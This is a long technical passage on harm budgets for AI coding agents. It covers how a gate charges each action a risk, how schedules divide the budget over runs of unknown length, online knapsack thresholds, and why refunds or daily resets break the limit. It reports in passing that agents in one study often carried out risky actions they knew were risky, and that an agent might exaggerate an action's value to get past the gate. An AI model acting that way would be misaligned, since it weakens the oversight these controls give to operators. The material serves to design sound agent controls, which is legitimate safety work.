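A language model's own rating of an action is the easiest risk estimate to get, but a rating of 0.02 is a probability of harm only if about 2% of the actions with that rating cause harm. A model may rank deployments correctly from safest to most dangerous while all its ratings are ten times too low, in which case the ledger would permit ten times the budgeted risk.

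Models can also know about a danger in general but fail to notice it in a particular case. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* found that agents passed more than 98% of tests of risk knowledge, but their performance fell by more than 23% when they had to identify risks in actual scenarios. They often carried out the risky actions.

A score is still useful for sorting actions into groups. Suppose the operator collects 600 test deployments that a model rated below 0.1, and none causes harm. By the 3/n rule, the charge for each deployment in this group is 0.005. That charge is based on the harmless trials, and the ratings only determine which deployments are grouped together. The operator must choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, and the agent must not be able to pick out the most dangerous deployments within a group.

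### Choosing a source for the charge

The table ranks the possible sources from most to least trustworthy as a basis for charges.

| Source | What it assumes | What the gate can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that make the harm impossible | The agent has no other way to reach the live records | A charge of zero |
| Repeated trials from realistic states | The trials are independent and cover the conditions of real runs | A charge of about 3/n, or more for higher confidence |
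| Records of similar past states | The description of the state includes everything that affects the risk | A charge that changes during the run |
| Calibration on whole runs | New runs resemble the recorded ones | A check on the total risk, but not individual charges |
| The average for a type of action | The agent's choices within that type are unrelated to risk | A rough charge for routine actions |
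| A language model's risk score | The score ranks actions roughly in order of danger | Grouping actions and deciding which to test |

If two sources give different charges for an action, the gate should deduct the higher one, because it is a valid bound if either charge is. If no source gives a defensible bound, the charge has to be 1, so the gate will refuse the action or pass it to a person.

The best plan for the shop is probably to combine permissions with trials. If permissions keep test runs and edits away from the live records, neither needs a charge, so the operator avoids the 600,000 harmless trials that each kind of action would otherwise require. The operator can then focus testing on the deployment, where 600 harmless trials are enough to support a charge of 0.005 with 95% confidence.

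## Dividing the budget over a run of unknown length

The charges in a run can't add up to more than δ, which limits how many risky actions the agent can take. If δ is 1% and the smallest charge the operator can justify is 0.00001, the gate can allow at most 0.01 / 0.00001 = 1,000 charged actions, however it divides the budget. About one in a hundred of the coding sessions Zhu and colleagues collected had more than 1,438 tool calls. A session that long can finish within the budget only if hundreds of its actions carry no charge.

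Statisticians face the same limit when a series of tests has no planned end. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, consider an operator who keeps replacing a control policy with new versions trained in simulation and tests each version before using it. Each test has some probability of passing an unsafe version. If that probability is the same every time, the probabilities add up to more than 1 after finitely many tests, and their sum is no longer a useful bound on the chance of ever passing an unsafe version.

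Tangri and Calliess therefore start with shrinking shares. Counting from zero, test k gets 1/((k+1)(k+2)) of the error budget, so the first three tests get a half, a sixth and a twelfth. Each share equals 1/(k+1) − 1/(k+2), so when the shares are added, everything after the initial 1 cancels and even an endless series adds up to exactly 1. Shares proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

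A tester can make up for a smaller share by collecting more data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that later candidates may therefore need larger samples, and are more likely to end without a verdict if the sample size is fixed. A gate can't do this during a run, because an action doesn't become safer by coming later. Once a schedule's limit falls below the smallest charge the evidence supports, the gate has to refuse every charged action.

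Actions with a charge of zero are exempt, so a run made up only of them could go on forever. *SGM* (2025), a method for approving an AI system's changes to itself, numbers only the attempts it tests when it divides its error budget. A gate should likewise number only the charged actions, or harmless file reads would move the deployment further down the schedule.

### Schedules and their charges

The table shows the largest charge each schedule permits for the i-th charged action when δ is 1%. The charges are in millionths, so the whole budget is 10,000 and the shop's deployment, with a risk of 0.005, needs 5,000.

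| Schedule | Limit for action i | Action 1 | Action 10 | Action 100 | Action 1,000 | Budget released by action 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split over a guessed 100 actions | δ/100, then 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Equal split over a guessed 1,000 actions | δ/1,000, then 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1% |
| Geometric decay (halving) | δ/2^i | 5,000 | 9.8 | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ | 9 × 10⁻²⁹⁸ | 99.9% |
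| Inverse square | δ × 6/(π²i²) | 6,079 | 61 | 0.61 | 0.0061 | 94% |
| Inverse with a logarithm | δ/(3.39 × i × ln²(i+1)) | 6,144 | 51 | 1.4 | 0.062 | 88% |
| Blocks of doubling length | δ/(b(b+1) × 2^(b−1)) in block b | 5,000 | 63 | 2.8 | 0.18 | 77% |
| 1% of what remains | 0.01δ × 0.99^(i−1) | 100 | 91 | 37 | 0.0044 | 10% |
| Constant to action 25, then falling as 1/i to action 1,438 | δ/(5.05 × the larger of i and 25), then 0 | 79 | 79 | 20 | 2.0 | 8% |

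Halving suits very short runs. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to bound the total error of an endless sequence of checks, and *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) uses it for AI systems that return to a regulator for repeated certification. Both uses require only a sequence that adds up to the budget, and halving is the easiest to write down. In an agent run, it would release nearly the whole budget within ten actions, but the median coding session has 25.

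The inverse-square schedule lasts longer but still gives early actions much larger limits. Its limit at action 1,000 is 0.0061 millionths, and the operator would need about 490 million harmless trials to support it under the 3/n rule. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses the version with a logarithm for an unlimited stream of edits that an agent makes to itself. That version's limit at action 1,000 is ten times higher, but still far below any charge an operator could likely justify.

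Dividing the run into blocks that double in size (one action, then two, then four, and so on) works somewhat better. Block b gets a budget of δ/(b(b+1)), split equally among its actions. Action 100 falls in block 7, which has 179 millionths to split among actions 64 to 127. Starting with a block of 25 actions instead of one would give ordinary sessions a steadier allowance.

Spending a fixed fraction of what remains lets later actions use what earlier ones leave unspent. The table doesn't show this advantage because its figures are for actions that all use their full limits. If the first 99 charged actions use almost nothing, action 100 may use almost 100 millionths instead of 37. However, no action can use more than 1% of the budget, so the deployment would never be allowed. A fraction of 50% would allow it only if no earlier action had used any of the budget.

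Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, vary the fraction. With T rounds planned, their default in round t is 1/(T − t + 1) of the remaining error budget, an equal share for each round still to come. Before the round's test begins, a language model reads the history and raises or lowers the fraction within set limits. Any budget unused in early rounds carries over to later ones, and the last round may use whatever is left. But the rule requires T, which an agent's operator doesn't know.

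### What it costs to guess the length

Splitting the budget equally over 100 actions leaves none for the last 900 actions of a 1,000-action run, while splitting it equally over 1,000 lets a 100-action run use only a tenth of it. Both mistakes reduce the useful work the agent can do, but neither can push the probability of harm above δ.

Planning for a range of run lengths is safer than relying on a single guess. *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* (2022) studies how to spend a fixed resource on requests that arrive one at a time, when the number of requests is unknown but between τ₁ and τ₂. It gives a simple spending sequence that secures a fraction 1/(1 + ln(τ₂/τ₁)) of the best possible result.

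The last row of the table applies this to the range from 25 to 1,438 tool calls, the median and 99th percentile in Zhu and colleagues' data. The fraction is 1/(1 + ln 57.5), or about a fifth. For any run length in that range, each action gets at least this fraction of the equal share it would have had if the operator had known the length from the start. At action 1,000 this schedule allows a risk of 2 millionths, over 300 times as much as the inverse-square schedule, because it reserves nothing for runs longer than 1,438 calls.

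The spending sequences in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty* never increase over time. That makes sense when late requests are no more valuable than early ones, since the late ones may never come. But in agents' tasks, the later actions are often more valuable. For example, a bug fix is worth little until the agent deploys it, which usually happens at the end.

### Any order of spending is valid

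Statisticians have to fix a trial's spending function in advance. A harm budget is more flexible, because the charge-sum bound requires only valid charges that add up to at most δ. The bound holds whether the agent spends the budget on its first action, on its last, or evenly across the run.

Work on error budgets has reached similar conclusions. *Conformance as a Distribution* considers a firm that divides one allowed error probability among several AI deployments. Any weights that sum to at most 1 preserve the guarantee, so the firm can put more of the budget where it expects certification to be most valuable. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) lets the shares depend on earlier results, as long as each share is fixed before its test and the total never exceeds the budget.

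*CASEL* (2026) applies the same accounting to agents' tool calls. Its optional ledger adds up the estimated harm of every call the system executes directly, and blocks direct execution of any call that would push the total over the budget. The resulting bound on expected harm depends only on that total. *CASEL* calls this "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee", because an ordinary calibrated estimate can be lower than the true risk. The ledger also doesn't count any harm from calls the system handles in other ways.

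A schedule therefore only divides the budget between early and late actions. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* uses no schedule and checks each step against the remaining budget. This wastes nothing if the run is short, but a few risky steps near the start can leave too little for the most important step.

How the operator divides the budget can still affect the agent's usefulness. Sun and colleagues divided the same 45% error budget among their three question-answering models in two ways, once equally and once to reduce running costs. Both divisions passed every check on three benchmarks, but the cheaper one lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3 percentage points and raised the observed error rate accordingly.

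Li proves that when the number of steps is known, equal shares give the highest guaranteed probability of safety under the product form. The gain is tiny for a 1% budget. Li also notes that uneven shares may work better in practice when some steps are harder than others.

The gate can apply a schedule's limits to each action separately or let unused allowance accumulate. If allowance accumulates, the gate adds up the limits for all actions so far and allows the next action if total charges would stay within that sum. Trials use their spending functions this way. Carrying allowance forward doesn't require a refund to the ledger, because the unused amount was never deducted.

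If unspent budget accumulates, the inverse-square schedule has released 94% of the total by the tenth action, so an agent that has made only low-risk edits can then deploy. But the schedule now restrains early spending so little that it works almost like having no schedule.

### An online knapsack problem

If any order is valid, the best use of the budget is the set of actions that achieves the most within δ. Finding that set is a *knapsack problem*, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit. Here the limit is δ, an action's weight is its charge, and its value is how much it contributes to the task.

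The gate has to solve the *online* version, in which items arrive one at a time and it must decide on each before seeing the next. Without further assumptions, no fixed rule can guarantee a good result. Suppose the first action has a value of 1 and would use the whole budget. If the gate allows it, no budget is left for the next action, which may be worth a million, but if the gate refuses it, the next action may be worth nothing.

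Chakrabarty, Zhou and Lukose, in *Budget Constrained Bidding in Keyword Auctions and Online Knapsack Problems*, solved a more manageable version for advertisers who bid for space beside search results with a fixed budget. They assume that every item is tiny compared with the knapsack, and that its value per unit of weight lies between known limits L and U. Their rule accepts an item if its value per unit of weight is at least

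Ψ(z) = (Ue/L)^z × (L/e)

where z is the fraction of the budget already used and e is about 2.718. The threshold starts below L, so the rule accepts everything at first. It then rises exponentially and reaches U when the budget is empty.

An operator could measure value in minutes of developer time saved and risk in units of 0.0001, a hundredth of the 1% budget. Suppose each action carries one unit of risk and saves between 1 and 100 minutes. The agent proposes 200 actions in four batches of 50, each batch more valuable than the last.

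| Value of each proposed action | Allowed out of 50 | Budget used afterward | Value needed for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 31 | 31% | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 28 | 59% | 10.0 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 25 | 84% | 40.8 minutes |
| 100 minutes | 16 | 100% | None allowed |

The actions allowed by the threshold rule save 2,942 minutes. A *greedy* gate, which allows everything until the budget runs out, would allow the first 100 actions and save only 600 minutes. A gate with perfect foresight would allow only the last 100 and save 7,000 minutes. The threshold rule achieves 42% of that saving, compared with 9% for the greedy gate.

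If the run ended after 100 proposals instead, the greedy gate would save 600 minutes, while the threshold rule would save 342 and leave 41% of the budget unused.

Chakrabarty and colleagues prove that a planner with perfect foresight achieves at most ln(U/L) + 1 times as much as their rule. That factor is 5.6 in this example, compared with 100 for the greedy gate. They also prove that no rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee a factor below ln(U/L), which is 4.6 here, under the same assumptions.

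The proof depends on the shape of the threshold curve. Every action the gate allowed was worth at least the threshold at the time, so the total value is at least the area under the curve. For this curve, the area up to any point is the current threshold divided by 5.6, including the flat stretch at the start where the rule accepts everything. Every refused action was worth less than the current threshold, so filling the whole budget with refused actions would have produced at most 5.6 times as much value. This holds wherever the run stops, so the gate doesn't need the run's length as an input.

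That caution can leave much of the budget unspent. In a simulation by Chakrabarty and colleagues, an advertiser with $1,000 stopped winning auctions about a fifth of the way through and finished with $425 left. It earned around 40% of the profit possible with perfect foresight. A modified rule, which bid more when plenty of money remained for the traffic still to come, earned more than 70% and left about $50. With real bids for the keyword "auto insurance", the original rule earned about half of the best possible profit and the modified one about two-thirds. Using the modified rule requires knowing the future traffic, which for an agent would mean knowing how many actions remain.

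Knowing the length and the kinds of items to expect would help much more. *Reoptimization in the dynamic and stochastic knapsack problem* (2026) studies items of equal value whose number and weight distribution are known. In this case, a rule that recalculates its threshold as items arrive falls short of the best result by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. That loss is small over a long run, whereas a gate without this knowledge may achieve only a fraction of the best result.

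The threshold can stay constant if the operator knows the mix of tasks in advance. Wang calculates a *shadow price* of risk, which is the extra useful work the system could do with slightly more budget. The gate grants an agent more sub-agents with real authority only while the extra value per unit of risk exceeds this price. The calculation assumes a few types of agent with known average behavior. A threshold that rises with spending is safer if the operator doesn't know what the agent will ask for next.

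Two problems remain before a gate could use the threshold rule. Someone other than the agent has to estimate each action's value, because the agent would have a reason to exaggerate whenever the gate refused it. The deployment also takes up half the budget, which breaks the assumption that every item is tiny, but the operator can reserve budget for the deployment and apply the rule to the rest. An agent can usually propose a refused action again later, so a refusal may set it back less than a lost auction sets back an advertiser.

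### How robot planners move risk between steps

Robot planners have divided risk budgets this way since 2008, but they can plan the whole journey before the robot moves. In an example from Ono and Williams, a race car can take a corner faster by following a more dangerous path. The driver accepts one overall risk of hitting a wall anywhere on the track. It makes sense to take little of that risk on a wide straight, where a bigger safety margin doesn't slow the car, and more of it at the corners.

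Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, find such a division in repeated rounds:

1. Divide the total risk equally among all the constraints, such as staying clear of each wall at each moment.
2. Convert each share into a safety margin and calculate the best path that respects all the margins.
3. Find the constraints whose margins the path doesn't touch, and take back part of their unused risk.
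4. Divide the recovered risk equally among the constraints that do hold the path back, which makes their margins smaller.
5. Calculate the path again, and stop when it hardly improves.

Suppose the total risk budget is 5% and there are 20 constraints, so each starts with 0.25%. At 15 of them, the true probability of hitting the wall is only 0.01%. If the planner recovers 30% of the unused risk, it gets back 0.072 percentage points from each, or 1.08 in total. The other five constraints then rise from 0.25% to about 0.47% each. The total is still 5%, and the new path can't be worse than the old one, because the old one still satisfies every margin.

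Ono and Williams tested the method on 237 random control problems with a 5% limit on the probability of failure. The average objective value, where lower is better, was about a quarter of that with an older, very cautious method. The measured probability of failure was 3.8%, so the planner used most of its budget, whereas the older method used less than 0.001%. A method based on random sampling reached a similar objective value but took 212 seconds per problem instead of 0.33.

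The original method produces one fixed sequence of controls. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) instead calculates the best response to every position the robot might reach. Its algorithm works backward from the last stage to find the choices that minimize the task's objective plus a penalty, λ, for each expected failure. It raises λ if the expected number of failures is above the limit and lowers λ if the number is below it.

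In a simulated Mars landing with real terrain data, the goal was to minimize how far the rover would have to drive afterward to visit scientific targets. With a 1% limit on the risk of landing in a dangerous spot, the best plan had an expected drive of 638 meters. With a 0.1% limit, the best plan aimed for a safer area, and the expected drive rose to 645 meters. The penalty for a failure in these solutions rose from 725 meters of driving to 801.

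The safer plan had a failure probability of 0.016%, leaving most of its 0.1% budget unused. The alternative near the first target exceeded the limit, and no better plan was available between the two. An agent's gate often has the same problem because it must approve or reject a deployment as a whole.

The union bound itself left little of the risk budget unused. In a separate path-planning problem with 50 steps, Ono and colleagues set limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% on the probability of failure. The failure rates in 10,000 simulated journeys were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%.

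These planners use the number of stages, a model of how each control changes the robot's position, and the probability distribution of the disturbances. An operator of a coding agent has no equivalent information. For example, nobody can specify the probability that a failed test will lead the agent to rewrite the database code, or how many more tests it will then run.

Part of the method still works for agents. If the agent's plan includes two deployments, the gate can reserve budget for each. If the agent later combines them, the gate can release the second reserve for other actions, just as the planner takes risk from constraints that don't need it. The gate can repeat this whenever the plan changes. A bad forecast may waste useful work, but it can't make the run exceed the limit on harm.

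### A short run and a long run

Suppose the shop's agent has a 1% budget and ends each run with a deployment, which carries a charge of 0.005. Every earlier action is an edit or a test that carries the minimum charge of 0.00001. In a run of 40 actions, the charges total 39 × 0.00001 + 0.005 = 0.00539, which is within the budget of 0.01. In a run of 900 actions, they total 899 × 0.00001 + 0.005 = 0.01399, which exceeds it.

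The table compares an equal split over a guessed 100 actions, the inverse-square schedule, and a reserve. The reserve sets aside 0.005 for the deployment and leaves the rest to the other actions, first come, first served. The other two schedules let unused allowance accumulate.

| Schedule | 40 actions: edits and tests allowed | 40 actions: deployment | 900 actions: edits and tests allowed | 900 actions: deployment |
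|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split over 100 | 39 of 39 | Refused, with 0.0036 available | 899 of 899 | Refused, with 0.0010 available |
| Inverse square | 39 of 39 | Allowed, with 0.0095 available | 899 of 899 | Refused, with 0.0010 available |
| Reserve for the deployment | 39 of 39 | Allowed | 500 of 899 | Allowed |

The equal split fails during the shorter run because it has released only 40% of the budget by the time the agent tries to deploy. The inverse-square schedule has released almost all of it by then, so that run succeeds. During the longer run, both schedules let the edits and tests use about 90% of the budget, and the agent spends 899 actions on work it can't deploy.

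Without accumulation, both schedules would perform worse. The equal split would block the deployment in both runs and every action after the 100th. The inverse-square schedule would block every edit and test from the 25th onward, because its limit falls below 0.00001 at that point.

The reserve is the only one of the three that allows the deployment in both runs, but it refuses 399 edits and tests in the long one. If the fix needs all 899, the agent will have nothing worth deploying. If it needs only some of them, a threshold rule could help the gate choose the most useful 500. If a long run turns out not to need a deployment, the gate will have refused hundreds of actions and left half the budget unused.

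For this job, reducing the charges would help more than any schedule. If permissions reduce the charge for edits and tests to zero, the 40-action run and the 900-action run each use 0.005 of the budget, and the agent can deploy at the end of either. The remaining 0.005 would cover one more deployment at the same risk.

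## Whether safe behaviour can earn budget back

Suppose the shop's agent has taken 500 actions with a charge of 0.00002 each, which uses up its 1% budget. The order records are intact, and the developer asks for the 1% back. The developer argues that the budget was there to cover a loss that never happened, and that the agent has now behaved safely 500 times in a row.

If the gate grants this refund, and another after every 500 harmless actions, the ledger will never show more than 1% used. But if the charges are exact and the actions independent, the probability of losing records is 9.5% over 5,000 actions and 63% over 50,000. The refunds break the second condition of the charge-sum bound, that all the charges in a run add up to at most δ.

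Out of 10,000 such runs, about 100 lose records during the first 500 actions, as the budget permits. The other 9,900 all qualify to have their budget restored, and about 99 of them lose records during the next 500 actions. These lucky runs had no unused budget to restore, because the 1% covered all 10,000 runs and the first 100 losses had already used it.

A record of 500 harmless actions is weak evidence that the agent is safe. By the 3/n rule, it shows with 95% confidence only that the risk per action is below about 0.6%, and that bound is 300 times the charge per action. Any useful evidence in the agent's history should lower the charges for later actions, not refund earlier ones.

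### The case for ignoring past risk

The developer's better argument is that the risk from the first 500 actions is sunk, so a decision about the next action should depend only on what can still go wrong. If a colleague started a new run on the same shop now, the gate would give it the full 1% risk budget. The developer asks why the gate should allow a deployment in that run and refuse an identical one in this run.

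Economists have had much the same dispute. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, describe a principle that Hammond called consequentialism, under which the best choice at a decision point doesn't depend on the larger set of decisions and chance events around it. Machina rejected the idea that everyone must follow this principle. Gul and Lantto quote the argument that risk someone has borne without harm is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant.

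Hammond also showed that someone who follows this principle, and whose choices are otherwise consistent, must be maximizing expected utility. An operator could maximize expected utility by pricing the loss of the records at, say, $100,000. A deployment with a 0.005 risk of losing them has an expected cost of $500, and the operator allows it whenever it is worth more than that. This operator can ignore past risk without contradiction, but has no cap on total risk. If 200 such deployments are worth making, and their risks are independent, the probability of losing records is 63%.

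### The whole policy and the next action

The two sides answer different questions. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018), which presents a planning method for tasks such as underwater exploration, defines *execution risk* as the probability that a policy will lead to failure in the future, given everything that has happened so far. This covers the whole policy at the start of a run, but only the remaining part after 500 harmless actions.

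Suppose the policy takes two blocks of 500 actions, and each block carries a 1% risk. The execution risk is 1.99% at the start and 1% after a harmless first block. Both figures are correct, but the developer is quoting the 1% when δ limits the 1.99%.

Repeated refunds fail even the developer's own test. If the gate will refund the budget again after the next 500 actions, and keep doing so, the risk for that block of 500 stays within the 1% limit, but the execution risk of the whole remaining run is well above it, even if past actions are ignored.

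A similar puzzle arises in control theory, in an example by Haviv. The best plan under a limit on the whole policy may no longer look best when the planner reaches a later state and applies the original limit from there. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) argues that the planner is then solving a different problem. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) resolves the example with a "risk-to-go", which carries the constraint forward to the remaining stages. The balance in an agent's ledger similarly carries the limit forward to the rest of the run.

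Surviving a risk does earn something, but very little. If the actions so far had a total risk of r and caused no harm, the execution risk of the rest can be as high as

(δ − r) / (1 − r)

With δ at 1% and r at 0.5%, that is 0.5025%. The agent has earned 0.0025 percentage points, which the product form already gives it. The developer's refund would be 200 times that gain.

### How alpha-investing pays rewards

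Some statistical methods do add to a budget as they go. In 2008, Foster and Stine, in *Alpha-Investing*, considered researchers who test one hypothesis after another, such as whether each of many genes affects a disease. A *discovery* is a test that declares an effect, and a false discovery declares one that doesn't exist. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) sets out the procedure:

1. Start with some wealth, for example 0.05.
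2. Choose the significance level α_j for the next test, using the discoveries so far.
3. If the test makes no discovery, subtract α_j/(1 − α_j) from the wealth.
4. If it makes a discovery, add a reward, which is usually equal to the target error rate α.
5. Never choose a level whose cost could make the wealth negative.

Suppose the target and the reward are both 0.05. The first test uses a level of 0.01 and finds nothing, so the wealth falls to 0.0399. The second test makes a discovery, which raises the wealth to 0.0899. The third uses a level of 0.03 and finds nothing, which lowers the wealth by 0.0309. The wealth is now 0.059, more than the initial 0.05.

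The reward is sound because alpha-investing limits a proportion, the expected number of false discoveries relative to the expected number of all discoveries. At a limit of 5%, one false discovery in 20 is acceptable, and so are 50 in 1,000. Each new discovery therefore raises the number of errors allowed. A limit on the probability of making any error would not loosen as discoveries accumulated.

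LORD is a later method in the family that *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) studied. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) explains that LORD estimates the proportion of false discoveries by adding up the significance levels of all tests so far and dividing by the number of discoveries. With a 5% target and four discoveries, the levels can add up to at most 0.20. A fifth discovery raises that limit to 0.25, adding 0.05 to the budget.

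LORD counts every test against the budget, although a test of a real effect can't produce a false discovery. Ramdas and colleagues proposed SAFFRON in 2018 to avoid this waste. It counts only tests with p-values above a cutoff, but counts each of them more heavily. Like LORD, it adds to the budget after discoveries. Most tests of real effects have small p-values, so when many effects are real, many tests use none of the budget.

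### What ADDIS-Spending recovers

A harm budget has more in common with ADDIS-Spending, which limits the probability of even one false discovery over an endless series of tests. Tian and Ramdas (2019) developed it in *Online control of the familywise error rate* to reduce two kinds of waste in an ordinary spending schedule. Such a schedule uses budget on tests of real effects, and it uses the full amount on tests where there is no effect, even when their p-values tend to be higher than chance alone would make them.

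The method sets two cutoffs, λ and τ. A test at level α_i takes α_i/(τ − λ) from the budget if its p-value falls between them, and nothing otherwise. With cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.75, a test at a level of 0.1% takes either 0.2% or nothing. If there is no effect and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it lands between the cutoffs half the time, so the test still takes 0.1% on average. When there is a real effect, the p-value is usually below 0.25, so the test takes nothing.

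ADDIS-Spending saves budget by using less of it on tests that couldn't have caused the error, or were unlikely to. It doesn't add budget after a discovery. In Tian and Ramdas's simulations, it found many more real effects than an ordinary schedule. But it requires the p-values to be independent, or to depend only on recent tests, whereas an ordinary schedule works with any dependence. Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath (2023) later improved the method in *An exhaustive ADDIS principle for online FWER control*, so that it makes at least as many discoveries, and sometimes more, with the same guarantee.

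Using the same trick for harm would require a charge that is zero when an action turns out well but still equals the action's risk on average. For a deployment with a 0.005 risk of losing the records, the charge would have to be 1 whenever they are lost. That is 100 times the whole budget, and the gate would deduct it only after the damage.

Tian and Ramdas also describe *online fallback*, which passes the level of a successful test on to later ones. The level can be reused because, if the discovery is real, that test could never have produced a false one, and if it is false, the error the method was meant to prevent has already happened. This reasoning doesn't justify refunding the budget spent on a harmless deployment, which could have destroyed the records but happened not to.

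### Accepting a proportion of harmful actions

An operator could instead guarantee a limit on harmful actions as a share of all actions, so that harmless actions would earn budget. The web agency's 10,000 runs a year come to about a million actions, at the mean of 101 tool calls per run that Zhu and colleagues measured. A limit of one harmful action in 10,000 would permit around 100 losses of order records a year. Reducing that to one loss in ten years would require a limit of about one in 10 million.

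The operator would also have to accept that reading a file can offset deleting a table. If the limit is 1% of actions, an agent could make 99 harmless reads and then one destructive deployment. This could happen without bad intent, because long runs contain many routine actions anyway. Counting only deployments would help, but the permitted number of losses would still grow with the number of deployments.

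A proportion seems reasonable for small mistakes that people can correct, such as putting a support ticket in the wrong category. But the agent's good record elsewhere doesn't help a shop that has permanently lost its orders.

### Privacy filters and odometers

*Differential privacy* has a closely related accounting problem. It limits how much the answers to questions about a database can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise to each answer. The *privacy loss*, ε, measures how much more likely an answer is with one version of the data than with another that differs in one person's record. Each answer adds to the loss, and analysts often choose their next question after seeing the last answer.

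*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines two tools for tracking cumulative privacy loss. A *privacy filter* has a fixed budget and, except with a small probability, cuts off access before the loss exceeds it. A *privacy odometer* has no preset budget and reports a running upper bound on the loss. An agent's gate with a ledger resembles a filter, while a dashboard that only displays accumulated risk resembles an odometer. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) points out that only the filter guarantees a bound fixed in advance.

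Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the losses remains valid when the analyst chooses both the number of questions and the loss from each along the way. A formula known as advanced composition can give a much smaller total. For 10,000 questions with an ε of 0.01 each, addition gives 100, while advanced composition gives about 10.5 with a failure probability of one in a million. But the formula assumes that the analyst fixed the number of questions and their losses beforehand, and it can give a false bound if the analyst chose them along the way.

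Later work recovered most of the difference with purpose-built filters. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) constructs filters that match advanced composition, including its constants. But *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) gives conditions under which a filter that uses a more detailed measure of privacy can violate its privacy guarantee within two questions. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) likewise finds that the additive filter is valid but that the natural filter for more detailed measures generally isn't.

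*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) considers an almost exact counterpart to the developer's refund. A filter allows another answer if, given the privacy actually lost so far, the chance of exceeding the limit on that answer is small enough. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of revealing the whole database and is otherwise blank. After every blank answer, nothing has leaked, so the filter allows one more. The probability of a full leak is 63% after 100 answers and 99.3% after 500, and it approaches certainty if the questions continue.

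Good outcomes can still be useful if the rule accounts for how it uses them. Taylor and colleagues built a valid filter that decides whether to take the next question before it considers the current answer. It needs a limit on the number of answers and divides one failure probability across all of them. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) proves that filters with access to past answers can sometimes allow arbitrarily more answers than filters without it.

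Part of that advantage comes from measuring an amount rather than a probability. If an answer revealed less than it might have, less information is public. A cap on money works the same way. If the gate sets aside $100 for a customer's refund and the shop pays only $20, the gate can release the other $80. The probability that a past action caused harm has no unused part to release.

### When the gate can return a charge

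A charge can return to the budget if the action never had a chance to cause the harm, because the correct charge was then zero. The table shows this rule applied to the shop.

| What happened | Can the gate return the charge? |
|---|---|
| A person cancelled the deployment while it was still waiting in a queue | Yes, all of it |
| The deployment ran and the records are intact | No |
| The connection failed, and nobody knows whether the database received the command | No, unless the logs show that it didn't |
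| The developer removed the new version after one day of a planned 30 | Only the charges for days that hadn't begun, if the gate had charged each day separately |
| New tests show that the deployment's risk was 0.001 and not 0.005 | Yes, 0.004, if the estimation budget covers the chance that the new figure is wrong |

The last case corrects a mistaken entry. Evidence for the correction has to come from proper tests of the risk, because a deployment with a risk of 0.005 turns out well 99.5% of the time anyway.

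### Fresh budgets every day

Resetting the budget on a schedule has the same effect as the developer's refund. If the gate allows up to 1% risk each day, regardless of what happened before, the probability of harm over a year can reach 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97.4%.

| A fresh 1% every | Harm permitted over a year | Budget per period that keeps the year within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1% | 1% |
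| Quarter | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| Month | 11.4% | 0.083% |
| Week | 40.7% | 0.019% |
| Day | 97.4% | 0.0027% |

Apple's first use of differential privacy on its computers had this weakness. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) inspected the software for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* and found that each piece of data a computer sent had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2. But the system renewed the budget daily and allowed a loss of up to 16 a day across four features, or 5,840 over a year. Tang and colleagues called for limits on both the daily loss and the loss over a device's lifetime.

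A risk budget can also reset every time a system makes a new plan. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, studied self-driving vehicles that plan several steps ahead, take the first step, and then plan again. Suppose a journey has 1,000 steps and a 1% risk limit, and each plan covers 20 steps. Each plan's proportional share of the risk is 0.02%. If every plan puts its whole share into the first step, the only one the vehicle takes before planning again, the risk over the whole journey can reach 20%.

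Their solution deducts each step's risk from the budget and adds a small fixed amount, d. If the budget starts at ρ₀, the limit after T steps is ρ₀ + dT. The refill doesn't depend on whether the vehicle has driven safely, and the stated limit includes all of it. An operator could run the shop's agent this way, starting with 0.5% and adding 0.001% each day. The total limit would then be 0.865% for the first year and 1.23% for the first two years.

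## Charging actions before they take effect

A harm budget works only if the gate deducts each charge before the action runs. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a deployment with a charge of 0.005 while the ledger has 0.006 left. The gate then goes through these steps:

1. Fix the exact action, including its arguments and the database it will touch.
2. Apply the hard rules, such as a ban on deleting backups, and refuse anything they forbid.
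3. Obtain the charge from a source the agent can't influence.
4. Compare the charge with the balance, leaving out any budget reserved for later actions.
5. Deduct the charge and permit that one action, in a single transaction.
6. If the action fails and the agent tries again, start over and deduct a new charge.

### Pricing the right action

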